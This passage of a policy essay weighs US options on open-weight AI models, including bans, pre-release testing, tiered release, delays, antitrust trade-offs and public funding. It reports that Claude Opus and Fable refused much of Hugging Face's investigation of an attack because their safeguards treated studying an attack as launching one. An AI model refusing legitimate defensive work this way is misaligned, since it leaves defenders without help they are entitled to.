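Amodei acknowledges that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but says this has never been his goal. The measures he prefers would also protect Anthropic. Chip controls and better defences against distillation slow its cheapest rivals, and large companies can more easily afford mandatory tests. If testing a model cost $5 million, Anthropic would spend 0.03% of its revenue for the first half of 2026, while a start-up that earned $20 million would spend a quarter of its revenue. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026)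 reports that Sacks calls Anthropic's strategy "regulatory capture". The exemption for weaker models partly addresses this charge, but a start-up that came close to the frontier would lose it.

Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed versions of a Massachusetts bill that differ in how strict their testing rules are. Anthropic endorsed a version that required independent testing for catastrophic risks every six months, with public reports and civil penalties. OpenAI endorsed a later version without those requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026).

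Testing prevents harm only if someone can block a model that fails. Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would give the federal government that power (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes requiring models from any country to pass tests before entering the American market. That would work on companies that host models, but a Chinese developer could still publish the weights without taking the tests. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective.

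### The letter in support of open weights

Twenty-five companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral and Hugging Face, signed an open letter on 24 July, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Google and OpenAI joined that weekend. A later copy, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has about 270 names, including Amazon and SpaceX. Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

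The signatories argue that open models let more organisations build on advanced AI, increase competition and give customers control over their data. They accept that nobody can recall the weights once they are released, but think that outsiders who can examine a model will find its flaws and improve its safeguards. They want the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions".

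Many of them profit from open models. Nvidia sells the chips, Microsoft and Amazon rent out the machines, and Mistral builds its business on open releases. Nvidia's interest extends to China. Jensen Huang, who led the campaign, resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access to American AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese executive used to run a company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

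The letter's many signatories disagree on some points. Two days before it came out, Axios described OpenAI and Anthropic as jointly warning policymakers about powerful open models. OpenAI wants a national framework for evaluating new models, and it could sign without giving that up because the letter opposes only "premature" restrictions.

The venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, another signatory, wants much more active support. Ramaswamy and Perault (2026), in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, call on the government to buy open tools, fund open research and provide public computing. They want enforcers to pursue people who use open models to cause harm rather than blame the models. The firm invests in AI start-ups, which would benefit from cheaper models and subsidised computing.

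Amodei agrees with the signatories about access, competition and customer control, but rejects their claim about safety. He thinks wide access to a powerful model is at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders.

### How much risk does a release add?

The marginal risk of a release is how much more harm is likely with it than without it. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an American government agency, considered marginal risk in a 2024 report. According to Ramaswamy and Perault, it concluded that the government should monitor open models but not restrict them.

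Suppose 10 criminal groups a year break into hospitals with the help of existing models. A stronger open model would enable four more attacks, but it would also prevent three by helping hospitals repair flaws. The release would add a net one attack a year, even though criminals would use the new model in many more.

The answer depends heavily on what the release is compared with. In July, K3 looked fairly harmless beside closed models that the testers ran without safeguards, but ordinary criminals cannot switch those safeguards off. By its developer's figure, K3.1 Pro later came close to the leading American models' July average on ExploitBench. If that figure is comparable with the testers' results, then in November anyone could download an ability that had been behind safeguards less than four months earlier.

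Comparing each release only with the previous open model can also hide how risk accumulates. If ten releases in a row each add one successful attack a year, each looks almost harmless, but together they add ten attacks a year. A government that judges releases by added risk therefore also needs a limit on the total.

The benefits of a new open model, like its harms, should be measured by what it adds to existing ones. If existing open models already give criminals most of what a new one offers, they probably give businesses most of it too. A supporter who counts only the extra harm from a release cannot fairly credit it with all the savings from open models.

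Both sides accept evidence from tests but disagree about what to do when the results are uncertain. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Özcan and colleagues reply that the lack of widespread catastrophic misuse so far does not show that open models are safe, and that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake. Amodei wants tests before release to settle the question, including whether open models are riskier at all.

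The strongest evidence for the signatories comes from the attack on Hugging Face. When its staff tried to investigate, Claude Opus and Fable refused much of the work because their safeguards treated studying an attack like launching one, so Hugging Face used the open GLM-5.2 instead. This shows that safeguards can get in the way of defenders, but not that everyone needs access. A closed developer could turn off some safeguards for defenders it has vetted, as Anthropic does with Mythos.

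### Why biology may need different rules

For most models, the added risk is small. A new model that writes slightly better scam emails adds little to what fraudsters can already get, and the same model can summarise contracts for thousands of firms.

Hacking ability is harder to judge because attackers and defenders use the same skill to find flaws. Software makers can often distribute a fix within days, though hospitals and factories may take months to install it. If defenders can use the model first, a later release may do little damage.

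Amodei expects biology to favour attackers much more. A sufficiently capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. There may be no small incident to serve as a warning. To use invented numbers, if a release raised the yearly chance of a $10 trillion pandemic by 0.1 percentage points, its expected cost would be $10 billion a year. No benchmark could reliably detect such a small change in probability.

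It is not clear how close models are to this point. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues compared two American reports on AI and biology, one from the National Academies and one from the research organisation RAND. Both found that AI systems could not yet create biological threats without considerable human expertise, but RAND warned that language models were rapidly approaching expert-level knowledge. Models have improved a great deal since that comparison.

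The public would also lose little if developers withheld dangerous biological skills, since an accountant or programmer has no use for them. Developers might be able to publish the rest of the model. Anthropic and the research company AE Studio have studied modular training, which could help developers separate dangerous knowledge from the rest. Other researchers are trying to make finished models "unlearn" such knowledge, but determined users may be able to train it back in.

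### Releasing models in tiers

Özcan and colleagues want the degree of openness to depend on demonstrated safety. Government safety institutes and specialists in fields such as biology would define the threats, design the tests and set the thresholds. The developer would then choose a form of release that fits the results:

| Result of the tests | Form of release |
|---|---|
| Below the risk threshold | Anyone can download the weights |
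| Above it, with clear scientific benefits | Approved researchers can download the weights, or use the model in a sandbox without getting them |
| Too dangerous for either | The weights stay private |

A sandbox is a controlled environment in which researchers can experiment while the developer keeps the weights. Medical databases such as UK Biobank already give sensitive data only to approved researchers.

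This would keep most open models available and concentrate control over the most dangerous ones. Its weakest point is letting approved users download the weights, because the weights can leak. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to selected researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. Keeping the model in a sandbox avoids this risk, but the developer can then close the sandbox or refuse a critic access.

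Tiers also fail if developers disagree about the thresholds. Özcan and colleagues point out that Anthropic flagged its closed Claude Opus 4 as a possible biological and chemical risk while DeepSeek published a model with better overall benchmark scores. Without common tests, nobody could tell whether DeepSeek's model was equally dangerous, because those scores do not show that it was.

### Waiting before release

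A government could instead make developers wait before publishing a model with dangerous abilities. Suppose that in January a closed model can find a new kind of software flaw, and by May an open model can too. If software makers need until July to repair most systems, a two-month wait would keep the open model from most attackers until those repairs are made.

Open models lag behind closed ones, which already provides some of this time. AISI estimates the lag at four to seven months for hacking. Defenders benefit only if the closed developer tells them what its model can do and they act on that information. Delaying open releases by a few months would do little against a biological threat that takes years to prepare for. It would also fail if one capable developer abroad refused to wait.

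Delaying open releases costs customers money. In the earlier example of a closed developer that earned $3 billion a month from its lead, two more months would bring it another $6 billion. The American chip rule could have the same effect as a long, unplanned delay. If it lengthened open models' average lag from 4.4 months to 10.4, and closed models kept improving at the rate Mozilla found, the best closed model could handle tasks 3.7 times as long as those the best open model could handle, up from 1.74 times.

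### Antitrust protection in exchange for open models

Closed developers have asked Congress for a safe harbour, a rule that would protect them from antitrust lawsuits when they cooperate against distillation and other security threats. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes granting this protection only to companies that promise to publish capable open models on a regular schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation.

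The schedule matters because American open releases have been irregular, so a company that builds on one cannot know when to expect the next. Regular releases would also give hosts more models to compete over. The institute, a conservative think tank, admits the models would have to be good enough to beat Chinese ones, safe enough to publish and unlikely to expose the developers' trade secrets. It thinks such models exist, but only within a narrow range.

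A developer that values its secrets more than the legal protection could decline the agreement. One that accepted might publish the weakest model the rules allowed, or attach a restrictive licence. By the institute's count, only 29% of American models above 20 billion weights use the permissive MIT or Apache 2.0 licences, compared with 81% of Chinese ones, so the agreement would have to specify the licence. An approaching release date could also put pressure on evaluators to approve a model. The antitrust protection could increase concentration if companies used their security meetings to coordinate prices or release dates.

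### Promoting American models, and China's response

The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, a bill by the Republican congressman Gabe Evans, would promote American open models. It would direct the Commerce Department to find out what keeps people from using them and to work with companies on removing those barriers (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, *Rep. Gabe Evans' Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee*, 2026). It would also publicise the risks of Chinese models (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). An Energy and Commerce subcommittee approved the bill on 1 September. Like Casar's tax bill, it will lapse on 3 January 2027 if Congress has not passed it.

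Promotion can help a good American model find users, but companies choose Chinese models mainly because they are cheap and capable. Warnings could reduce harm by pointing out real weaknesses, such as agents that attackers can easily hijack. Buyers may start to ignore warnings if officials criticise foreign models for faults they overlook in American ones. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the government to make safer American open models a national priority, which would do more to reduce misuse than promoting existing ones.

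*Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, accuses Congress of a double standard for promoting American open models while warning against foreign ones, and presents China's releases as international cooperation. China also has practical reasons to support open releases. A developer short of chips can still gain foreign users, because they run the models on their own computers, and other developers build on its models. The Manhattan Institute counts more than 151,000 models on Hugging Face derived from Alibaba's Qwen.

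Beijing's support may not last. In 2025 Özcan and colleagues noted doubts that the Chinese government would keep allowing open releases if they conflicted with its strategic interests. So far the clearest moves away from open releases have come from companies rather than Beijing, such as Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen4-Max closed. Amodei thinks China might agree to limited cooperation on preventing AI-assisted biological weapons, because a pandemic would threaten China too.

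### Publicly funded models and computing

Governments can also pay for open models. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) argues that published weights are of little use to people who cannot afford to run them. It calls for public money to run and improve models as well as train them, and for public institutions to maintain them. Three of the four authors belong to groups with a stake in such funding, two to the Public AI Network and one to AI Sweden.

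A modest budget can pay for a national open-weight model, as Switzerland's Apertus shows. Two public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025. Its training took 6.3 × 10^24 operations. A chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second would need about 4.4 million hours to do that, which would cost $13 million at $3 an hour. This rough estimate leaves out staff and failed experiments. Anthropic spent nearly 700 times as much on computing in the first half of 2026, although that figure includes the cost of serving customers.

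Apertus is more open to inspection than Kimi, but it is too small to push down the price of frontier models much. Its small size also means it probably adds little misuse risk. Public models can also struggle to find users. In May 2025, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had about 6 million monthly downloads on Hugging Face, roughly 200 times as many as OLMo 2, a similarly sized model from the non-profit Ai2. Tan and colleagues accept that public projects can be slow, wasteful or captured by special interests, but point to GPS and the physics laboratory CERN as successes.

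Public computing is a cheaper way for a government to support many projects. In the United States, the CREATE AI Act would make permanent a pilot programme that gives researchers and students access to computing, data and models. Senators from both parties have reintroduced the bill, according to FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource*, but Congress has not passed it. Such a programme would help universities depend less on large companies for research, though it would still buy its chips from the same few suppliers. It could also require safety tests before anyone used its computers to train a powerful model.

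### What each choice would do to tax

These policies affect both how much profit closed developers make and how much AI use passes through a seller that can collect a tax.

| Policy | Closed developers' profits | Use that passes through sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Banning Chinese models | Higher in the United States | More at first, but some users would run banned models privately |
| Testing capable models | Higher if the tests keep strong open models back | About the same for models that pass |
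| Releasing in tiers | Higher for the most dangerous models | All of it for models that stay closed |
| Delaying release | Higher until the wait ends | More until the wait ends |
| Trading antitrust protection for releases | Lower if the open models are good | Less if large users run the models themselves |
| Promoting American open models | Slightly lower | About the same, with more of it through American hosts |
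| Funding public models | Lower only if the models are good enough to compete | Depends on who runs them |

Restricting open models would be a poor way for the United States to raise revenue. A ban would mostly move profit from American customers, many of which pay corporate tax now, to closed developers that do not yet pay it.
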